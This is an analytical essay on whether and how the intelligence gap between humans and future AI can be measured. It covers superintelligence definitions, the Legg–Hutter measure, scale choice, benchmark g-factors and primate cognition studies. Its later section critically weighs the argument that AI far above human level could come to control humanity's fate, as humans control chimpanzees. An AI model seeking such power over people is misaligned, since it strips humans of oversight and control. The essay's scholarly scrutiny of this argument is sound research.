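# Reference classes for estimating the intelligence gap between humans and advanced AI

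## What does it mean for one mind to be far more intelligent than another?

People who argue about how far artificial intelligence (AI) could surpass humans rely heavily on comparisons. Some cite the gap between humans and chimpanzees, or between Albert Einstein and an ordinary person. Others cite the gap between modern people and their Stone Age ancestors, or between engines and muscles. Each comparison uses a gap that people know something about as a guide to one that nobody has observed. The unobserved gap is an intelligence gap, which is a difference in general problem-solving ability between two minds or groups. It has no agreed unit.

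Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could endanger humanity, popularized a picture of intelligence as a single line. A mouse is near one end, a chimpanzee is further along, an ordinary person and Einstein are close together after that, and a long empty stretch beyond Einstein is left for machines. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject any such line. They write that intelligence is poorly defined, especially as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They prefer to ask about power, the ability to change one's environment, and they see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI.

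This question combines two disagreements. The first is whether minds as different as a mouse, a person and a computer program fit on a single line. The second is whether, if they do, the distances along the line mean anything. Someone can accept the order in Yudkowsky's picture and still think the spacing is arbitrary.

### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of known cases similar enough to a new case to help estimate something about it. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular airliner will crash next year can look up the crash rate for all airliners, for that model, or for that airline's planes. The airliner belongs to all three classes, but their crash rates differ, and nothing about the airliner determines which rate to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

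A future AI system also belongs to many classes. It could be grouped with species, because it is a new kind of mind, or with electricity and the internet, because it is a product that firms sell and customers adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor group it with electricity and the internet. It could also be grouped with machines that take over work from living bodies, such as the steam engine, or with organisations, because one system can run as many copies at once. The choice of class largely determines the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that electric dynamos had almost no effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around them. Someone who compares AI to dynamos will expect slow change that people control, while someone who compares it to a new species will expect it to have abilities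 that humans cannot follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that AI risk has no useful reference class, unlike car accidents, for which insurers have data on many similar events. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, quotes this remark. The remark concerns the probability of a catastrophe, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use a class of past technologies to reason about the pace of change. In practice, then, the disagreement is over which reference class to use and how much to rely on it.

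The airliner case is also easier than the AI case in two ways. Insurers have thousands of flights to count, whereas only one species builds rockets. Insurers also want a frequency, which needs no unit, but the size of an intelligence gap can't be expressed as a number until we choose a unit for it.

For these reasons, it helps to ask the same three questions about every comparison: what differs between the two sides, what is the same, and what unit is the gap measured in? Suppose two pupils have the same age and schooling, but only one has a pocket calculator. The calculator differs, the pupils' brains are about the same, and the unit is correct sums per minute. The gap may be a hundredfold, but it comes from the calculator and has no bearing on which pupil writes the better essay. In the AI debate, the two sides of a comparison usually differ in several ways at once, and the unit is not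 stated.

### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel trace the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the topic, used the word for a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all" the domains that people care about.

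The two definitions are similar, but Good's covers all intellectual activities while Bostrom's allows a few exceptions, and this difference matters for measuring a gap. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states Good's version strictly, defining a machine as superintelligent if and only if its intelligence far surpasses that of every human in every intellectual domain. A machine would therefore not qualify if even one person came close to it in a single domain.

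Definitions also differ in which humans they compare the machine with. Good compared it with the cleverest individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires a superintelligent system to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A machine that beat every living person one at a time could meet Good's definition but not the report's, because a whole research field can do things that none of its members can do alone. The step from "human level" to "superintelligence" is therefore much longer on the report's definition than on Good's. The definitions also don't quantify "far" or "greatly".

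Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide up the work. A quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, though it is not necessarily faster or better at the tasks they can do. The usual example of a quality difference is the one between humans and other animals.

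The three forms differ in how well anyone can measure them. Speed has a natural unit, since a mind that thinks ten times as fast finishes the same thinking in a tenth of the time. A collective can be measured by its number of members, but its output does not grow in proportion. In the reading-group summary's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. A group also needs a task that divides into parts, and its members must spend effort communicating. Quality has no comparable measure, and according to the summary it is not obvious how one would multiply it by a factor. "A thousand times more intelligent" therefore has a clear meaning for speed, a loose one for collectives, and no settled meaning for quality, which is the form that the comparison with animals is meant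 to illustrate.

Bostrom argued that the three forms of superintelligence could lead to one another. A fast mind or a large collective could, given time, design a mind of higher quality, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different tasks. This argument concerns what each form could eventually achieve, and it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much speed, for example, would be equivalent to a given gain in quality.

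### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to put every possible mind on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent, in their framework, is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game with two coins, in which the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps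 count will notice and change its guess, and will collect more than an agent that does not. A score for general intelligence adds up results of this kind over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and yields the next action. The rule can be a computer program or a person pressing buttons.
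- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
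- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests reward the same habit. A candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though a more elaborate formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor to define intelligence. The dispute matters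 because the weights combine the separate results from each environment into one score and largely determine what that score measures.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, excels in one fairly complex environment and fails everywhere else, so it scores below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward and tends to repeat them. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Hutter, scores highest because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward over all environments, but no computer can run it. Humans are harder to place. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but could not tell how they would do in complex ones, because the human brain is so specialised for handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms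 might score close to humans.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Calculating K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the environment, which means finding out what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter accepted this and presented their formula as a definition. They suggested that a practical test could approximate the sum by sampling environments.

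Dependence on the reference machine is a deeper problem for comparing minds. Switching machines lengthens a program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. That is harmless for many purposes, but program length appears in an exponent in this formula, so a 30-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

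*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how heavily Legg–Hutter scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter pick any agent that a computer can run and construct an environment that gives normal rewards as long as an agent behaves exactly as the chosen one would, and no rewards after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight. This can bring the chosen agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. A similar construction can make AIXI, the supposedly ideal agent, score close to zero. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also called the machines they constructed unnatural, which leaves open the possibility that all reasonable machines give roughly similar scores, but no one has found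 a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to solve this problem by finding a stable average over all machines, but proved that none exists.

Even with the machine fixed, scores are a poor guide to the size of an intelligence gap. Leike and Hutter note that, with a suitable choice of weights, an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the most intelligent agent possible would then score less than twice as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. If so, an AI that matched people in simple environments and far outdid them in complex ones would score only slightly higher, even though complex problems are where one would look for superintelligence.

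Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which describes its use of their measure as non-literal. The report takes from the measure the idea of a continuum from human-level systems through superintelligence to AIXI, but it doesn't place any system at a particular point on that continuum.

### Rescaling the line

The difficulty with distances arises for any score that has no unit, not just the Legg–Hutter formula. Suppose a hypothetical test gives a mouse 1 point, a chimpanzee 10, an ordinary person 100 and a genius 200. One researcher plots the raw scores, and another plots their base-10 logarithms, which count how many times you must multiply 1 by ten to reach each score.

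| | Score | Step from the row above | Logarithm | Step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | | 0 | |
| Chimpanzee | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary person | 100 | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Genius | 200 | 100 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

On the plain scale, the genius is further from the ordinary person than the ordinary person is from the chimpanzee, and the human range takes up half the line. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the genius and the ordinary person is less than a third of the gap between the ordinary person and the chimpanzee, much as in Yudkowsky's picture. The order and the facts about who solved what are the same in both columns.

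The choice of scale also changes what a forecast means. Suppose someone predicts a machine as far above the genius as the ordinary person is above the chimpanzee. On the plain scale, that machine scores 290, less than one and a half times the genius's score. On the logarithmic scale, it scores 2,000. Unless the forecaster names the scale, the prediction could mean either of these very different machines.

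Real achievements can't decide between the scales. If great scientists make many times more discoveries than ordinary ones, they could have a large lead in intelligence, with discoveries rising in proportion to it, or a small lead, with discoveries rising steeply with each extra bit of intelligence. Both accounts predict exactly the same discoveries by the same people, and differ only in how they assign numbers to intelligence.

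A unit with a meaning outside the test would break the tie. Chess has one in the Elo rating, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger will take from the weaker. Hours to finish a job, the number of people needed to match one machine, or the energy a society commands would also work, each for its own purpose. A gap in one of these units is a real quantity, but it is a gap in chess results, hours or energy, and treating it as a gap in intelligence requires a separate argument.

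### Uneven profiles

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence can be measured along a single line. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI systems are superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and even within one domain they mix superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They argue that if someone listed every type of cognitive task, gave each a weight, tested a system on all of them and combined the results into one number, there would always be other, equally plausible weights that gave a very different number. They add that talk of an "intelligence explosion" depends on such a line, because only a quantity can grow exponentially.

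Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best evidence shows how little can be concluded from a single failure. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that no person notices, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics took such cases as proof that the programs understood nothing. In later experiments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. If all ability lay on a single scale, one absurd mistake would place a system below us, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Successes call for the same caution, because an above-average IQ test result does not show that a language model has the broad abilities that may accompany such a result in a person.

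A statistical finding points the other way. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor, *g*, to explain the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern across 39 language models and 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. The usual figure for human test batteries is 40 to 60%.

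Part of that result arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. With the time trend removed, the factor still explained 77%. The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a result on four benchmarks, where the factor's share dropped from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models built for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. He also found that once he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and read this as a sign of underlying specialisation. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it pushes the average remaining correlation to about −0.25 whether or not the models specialise.

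The strong factor does not refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel. All the subjects were language models with similar designs and overlapping training data, and all the tests were written problems whose answers can be marked by computer or against an answer key. A ranking of such systems may not extend to dogs, octopuses or people. The scale also has no fixed ends. Krakauer set the weakest of the nineteen models at 0 and the strongest at 100, so adding a better model would lower every score above 0, even though the older models had not changed.

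The case for strangeness also has a gap. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine designs differ. Different designs do make different profiles likely, but a machine's profile could be very uneven and still lie above the human level at every point. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers the related idea that humans and machines might level out overall, with some human strength to offset every machine strength, and observes that this becomes harder to defend with each new domain in which machines pull ahead.

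### Supersized machines

The most effective reply to the charge of vagueness is a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human, and never explains that they are a joke. One proof holds that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of girth times the square of height. Since there are infinitely many ways to measure size, the proof continues, any machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others, so the prediction of a larger machine is too ill-defined even to be false. Other proofs parody the argument that humans can always join up with their machines.

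In its response to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that some comparisons of intelligence are clear even if others have no answer. It may be unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that fact couldn't predict much about either Mozart or the shrew.

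If one mind exceeds another on every dimension of intelligence that anyone cares about, it ranks higher however those dimensions are weighted. Weights matter only when each mind is better on some dimensions. Good's definition of superintelligence excludes such cases because it requires superiority in all intellectual activities. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, so people can still disagree about how much those exceptions count. Neither definition needs a single overall scale to establish which mind is ahead. To that extent, the objection that intelligence has many dimensions does not count against them.

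The reply shows that if a machine compared to people as the jumbo jet does, we could call it far more intelligent even though the word "intelligent" is vague. It does not show that AI will become such a machine. A system that is brilliant at some times and inept at others, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, is still like the snake, and the vagueness still makes the comparison unclear.

The reply also doesn't establish how large a gap is, which is hard to settle even for physical size, where the units are excellent. A jumbo jet is about 70 metres long and can weigh some 400 tonnes at take-off, so compared with a person of 1.7 metres and 70 kilograms, it is about 40 times as large by length and more than 5,000 times as large by mass. Everyone agrees that the jet is larger, but how much larger varies more than a hundredfold with the choice of dimension. We have no units like metres or kilograms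 for comparing the intelligence of Mozart and the tree shrew.

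## What does the gap between humans and other animals show?

Without a unit for intelligence, people who compare humans with other animals usually compare what each side can do to the world. Humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and chimpanzees have no say in what happens to humans. Several prominent writers on AI take this difference in power as a guide to what minds above the human level could do. Their argument has three steps:

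1. Human and chimpanzee brains are built alike, with the same parts in much the same arrangement.
2. A modest biological change separates the two brains, and a vast difference in power followed it.
3. A further change in minds, this time in machines, could therefore produce another such difference.

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws his line of intelligence from mouse to Einstein and writes that a chimp "couldn't tell the difference between Einstein and the village idiot". Bostrom, in a short essay also called *Superintelligence* (2009), credits human dominance to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the situation of gorillas, which share an ancestor with humans and now depend on human choices for their survival. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher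 Joseph Carlsmith restates the reasoning as an argument that chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. He calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

Yudkowsky's version of the argument conflicts with its first step. He says that Einstein and the "village idiot" are very close in brain design and that both are far from the chimpanzee. If humans are that far from chimpanzees, a machine might need to be equally far beyond humans to gain a comparable advantage. The argument is more alarming if the distance is short, because then a small improvement on humans might be enough. Yudkowsky's evidence is that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, but chimpanzees have all three too.

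### Brain size and neuron counts

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method of counting neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei left in the liquid. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues applied it to the brain of one adult male African elephant. They cut the right half into 381 pieces, counted the cells and doubled the totals. The table compares their results with figures for humans and chimpanzees. Brain tissue is only slightly denser than water, so a brain's mass in kilograms is roughly its volume in litres.

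| | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | perhaps 30 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Both chimpanzee neuron counts are estimates. The whole-brain figure assumes that chimpanzees resemble gorillas and orangutans, which have about a third as many brain neurons as humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development.

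Neither brain size nor the total number of neurons can explain the gap on its own. An elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues suspect that the elephant needs so many there to control its trunk, which has no bones or joints. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that supports planning and reasoning, weighs twice as much in the elephant as in a human but has a third as many neurons. About 10,800 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of the elephant's cortical surface, compared with about 80,000 in humans.

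Researchers long preferred the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score 7 to 8, the highest of any species, but the rest of the ranking makes little sense. Elephants score 1.3, about the same as camels, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, whose behaviour is more flexible. Herculano-Houzel had proposed instead that ability follows the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. But elephants have three times as many of these neurons as humans, so the 2014 paper proposes counting only neurons in the cortex. In favour of this measure, she correctly predicted before the count that an elephant's cortex would have far fewer neurons than a human's.

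Cortical neuron counts therefore put these three species in a plausible order, but they don't predict the size of the gap. Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but nobody would describe humans as only twice as powerful. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies in which people's counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion, from 14.7 to 32 billion and from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of that spread comes from differences in method, but counts differed by a factor of about two within each study, as much as the human and chimpanzee averages differ, so if the count alone determined ability, some people would be closer to a chimpanzee than to some other people.

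The counts mostly support the first step of the argument made by the writers on AI. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), also from Herculano-Houzel's group, finds that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. It has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the share of them in its cortex is not the highest among primates. In these respects it is a large primate brain, but its proportions may be less ordinary. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites early twentieth-century measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, made up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's.

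The second step depends on what counts as modest. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, small changes in how genes are switched on and off, which prolong growth before birth, may help explain the larger human brain. In laboratory-grown tissue, the human cells that give rise to neurons spent nearly five hours longer in one phase of their division cycle than the chimpanzee cells did. The genetic changes are modest, but they may help to build a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is a large difference.

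### One set of tests for apes and children

Brain anatomy can't show what the extra neurons do. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out by testing. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 children aged two and a half from a German city. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

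Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities is larger, or choosing a tool that works. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people.

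| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward as containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to the right cup | 72% | 74% | 73% |

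The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans differ from apes mainly in skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills let children build the rest of their abilities later. They also acknowledged that humans could instead be specialized in reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause.

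The averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The social score averages three groups of tasks, one of which is a single copying task with three trials. Without that task, the children's lead on the social score would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. Guessing also affects the physical and social scores differently, because lucky guesses were possible on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

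Human experimenters ran all the tests, which might have favoured the children. Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers, and Henrike Moll reply in *The Gap is Social* (2010) that in earlier studies of many of the same tasks, apes did no better with an ape as their partner, and that the children were shyer in the test room than the apes were. Tomasello and Moll add that the scores showed no general factor of the kind that Spearman found in people.

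Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found results largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result for ravens. Either monkeys, ravens and apes are about equal in the skills the tasks measure, or the tasks are too coarse to show the differences. If the tasks are too coarse, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that the two have equal physical understanding.

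The tie also doesn't last. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) describes a later study in which Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared 48 children with 49 young apes, all between two and four years old. The two groups performed about equally on physical tasks at age two, but the children then improved every year while the apes hardly changed. By age three, most of the children could pass 80% of the physical tests, and most of the apes could pass 20%. Either a faster-developing brain or two more years of learning from adults would produce this pattern.

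### Memory for numerals

Chimpanzees appeared to outperform people in one memory test. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. A touch screen showed five numerals in random places for 210 milliseconds, then covered them with white squares. Ayumu touched the squares in the right order on about 79% of trials. None of the nine human subjects came close, and Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory of this kind than adult humans.

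Ayumu had practised for many sessions, however, whereas the humans had no practice. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the five-numeral task, and both matched him. Read and colleagues describe another experiment, by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, in which people with similar training scored 90% against Ayumu's 80%. The trained groups were tiny, but two people are enough to refute a claim that humans can't do something.

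The original claim has persisted despite the correction. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who rejects the comparison between chimpanzees and AI, still states in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Later research has also repeated the flaw. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (2023) reports that when asked to touch four numerals in order, Ayumu and another chimpanzee started to respond after about 0.7 seconds, while people took between 1 and 1.5 seconds, but again the people were untrained.

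Read and colleagues argue that humans in fact have the larger working memory, which is the number of items an animal can keep in mind while using them. They put it at 2 ± 1 for chimpanzees, compared with the classic figure of 7 ± 2 for humans. Their main evidence is nut-cracking. At Bossou in Guinea, a chimpanzee must put a nut on a loose stone and hit it with a second stone, and about a quarter of the chimpanzees there never learn to, although they watch others do it every day. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees put the nut on an exposed tree root instead, so they have only two objects to keep track of, and all of them learn.

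This estimate comes closer to using a natural unit than most in this debate, since it counts items. But it assumes that an ape and a child who pass the same test hold the same number of items in mind. The human figure is also uncertain. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can hold about four items in focus, and attributes the higher figure to tricks such as silent rehearsal. The human advantage is three and a half times with the higher figure and twice with Cowan's.

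### Macphail's hypothesis

The history of Ayumu's record illustrates a general difficulty in comparing species. When one species fails a test that another passes, the cause may be the apparatus or the animal's eyesight, hands or appetite for the reward, rather than a lack of intelligence. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that no experiment had shown a difference in intelligence between any two non-human vertebrates after allowing for such factors. He proposed that scientists should therefore assume there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative" among them. On this view, a goldfish learns by the same general mechanisms as a chimpanzee and to the same level. Macphail made an exception for humans, whose advantage he attributed to a specialised capacity for language.

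Other researchers were mostly hostile. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two of them called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". It was hard to refute all the same, and much of the best evidence against it came decades later. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, collect several cases:

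- **Hidden movement.** An experimenter puts food in a container, passes the container behind several screens and then shows that it is empty. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family work out where the food must be. Lemurs and several other mammals fail, although they succeed when they can see the food move.
- **Swapped cups.** An experimenter hides food under one of two cups and switches their positions. Parrots and primates follow the food. Cats, dogs, pigs, goats, dolphins and bears either fail or may be relying on simpler learned cues.
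- **Proportions.** An animal chooses between samples drawn from two jars that contain different mixtures of good and worthless objects. Great apes and the kea, a New Zealand parrot, compare the proportions. Capuchin monkeys seem simply to avoid the jar with the most worthless objects.

The pattern of scores matters more than any single failure. Parrots score like apes, though the two are only remotely related, while mammals much closer to apes fail. We wouldn't expect this if differences in bodies and senses explained the scores, because close relatives should then score alike and distant ones should differ most.

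This makes strict equality hard to believe but doesn't settle every case. Bastos and Taylor themselves describe apes that kept failing to get food out of a tube containing a trap until the experimenters let them pull the food instead of pushing it. In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, the psychologist Tom Zentall adds that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because a defender can always blame some untested feature of the experiment.

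The picture of intelligence rising along a line from mouse to human has problems whether or not Macphail was right. If he was right, mice and chimpanzees are equally intelligent, and only humans are more so. That would fit the second step of the argument, since one added capacity would account for the whole gap. If he was wrong, as the evidence suggests, nonhuman animals do differ in intelligence, but the differences don't follow brain size or kinship, and none of them gave any species control over the rest.

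### Brain, upbringing and culture

The comparison that people usually have in mind is between an educated adult today and a chimpanzee in a forest. The adult has a different brain, but also had years of teaching and inherited a language, numbers, tools and institutions that nobody now alive invented. Two factors therefore change at once, and separating them requires two more cases:

| | With human upbringing and culture | Without them |
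|---|---|---|
| Human brain | A modern adult | A child raised alone or by chimpanzees |
| Chimpanzee brain | A chimpanzee raised by people | A wild chimpanzee |

Nobody can ethically run the experiment in the top right corner, which would mean raising a child without culture. Tomasello and Moll expect that such a child "would cognitively not be very different from the apes", because it would have the human ability to absorb culture but none to absorb. Carlsmith similarly thinks that one person, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Vinding concludes that human power comes mostly from interactions between brains, because a single human brain "does not accomplish much in isolation". These are informed guesses. Children have occasionally grown up with little human contact, but their cases don't settle the question because they also suffered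 neglect that would harm any mind.

Herrmann and colleagues tested toddlers to reduce the influence of culture, but even their experiment could not remove it. The children had already spent two and a half years with talking adults. The sanctuary apes had grown up around human carers, but such carers do not raise apes the way parents raise children.

The standard reply is that only human brains can take in human culture, and the bottom left case in the table supports this. Tomasello and Moll describe experiments by Felix Warneken and colleagues with three young chimpanzees raised by people. The chimpanzees coordinated well with a human partner to get food out of a device but took no interest in games without a reward. When the partner suddenly stopped, none ever tried to get the partner to resume. Children of 18 and 24 months played the games eagerly, and every child tried at least once to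 get the partner to resume. In related studies, infants offered to swap roles with an adult and helped in many situations, while the same three chimpanzees never offered to swap and helped only by fetching objects that someone was straining to reach.

Three animals are a small sample, and these experiments tested cooperation, which is only one part of culture. Still, no chimpanzee, however it was raised, has come near an adult human's command of language, mathematics or technology. Biological differences must therefore be part of the explanation.

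The reply implies that the human brain is necessary for the gap, but not that it accounts for all of it. Suppose that a chimpanzee brain with human culture achieves little, and so does a human brain without culture. Then replacing the human brain with a chimpanzee's would remove nearly all of the gap, and so would removing the culture. If each factor were credited with what disappears in its absence, both would get close to 100%, for a total of almost 200%. Because the two factors work together, no calculation can divide the gap into separate shares for brains and culture.

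This changes what the second step can show. Biology made culture possible, but humans' power came later, as people accumulated knowledge over many generations. The first modern humans had brains similar to today's but almost none of today's power. People also dispute whether learning to accumulate culture was a change that can happen only once, which matters a great deal to the third step.

### From this gap to the next

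The third step extends the pattern to machines, but the pattern consists of one case. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases and finds none. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to prevent it. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

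Neuron counts support the same objection. Macaques and baboons have between 1 and 3 billion neurons in the cortex, chimpanzees about 8 billion and humans about 16 billion. Chimpanzees have roughly three to eight times as many as these monkeys but no control over them, while humans have only twice as many as chimpanzees and control the fate of both chimpanzees and monkeys. The two comparisons would therefore give very different estimates of how much power additional neurons bring.

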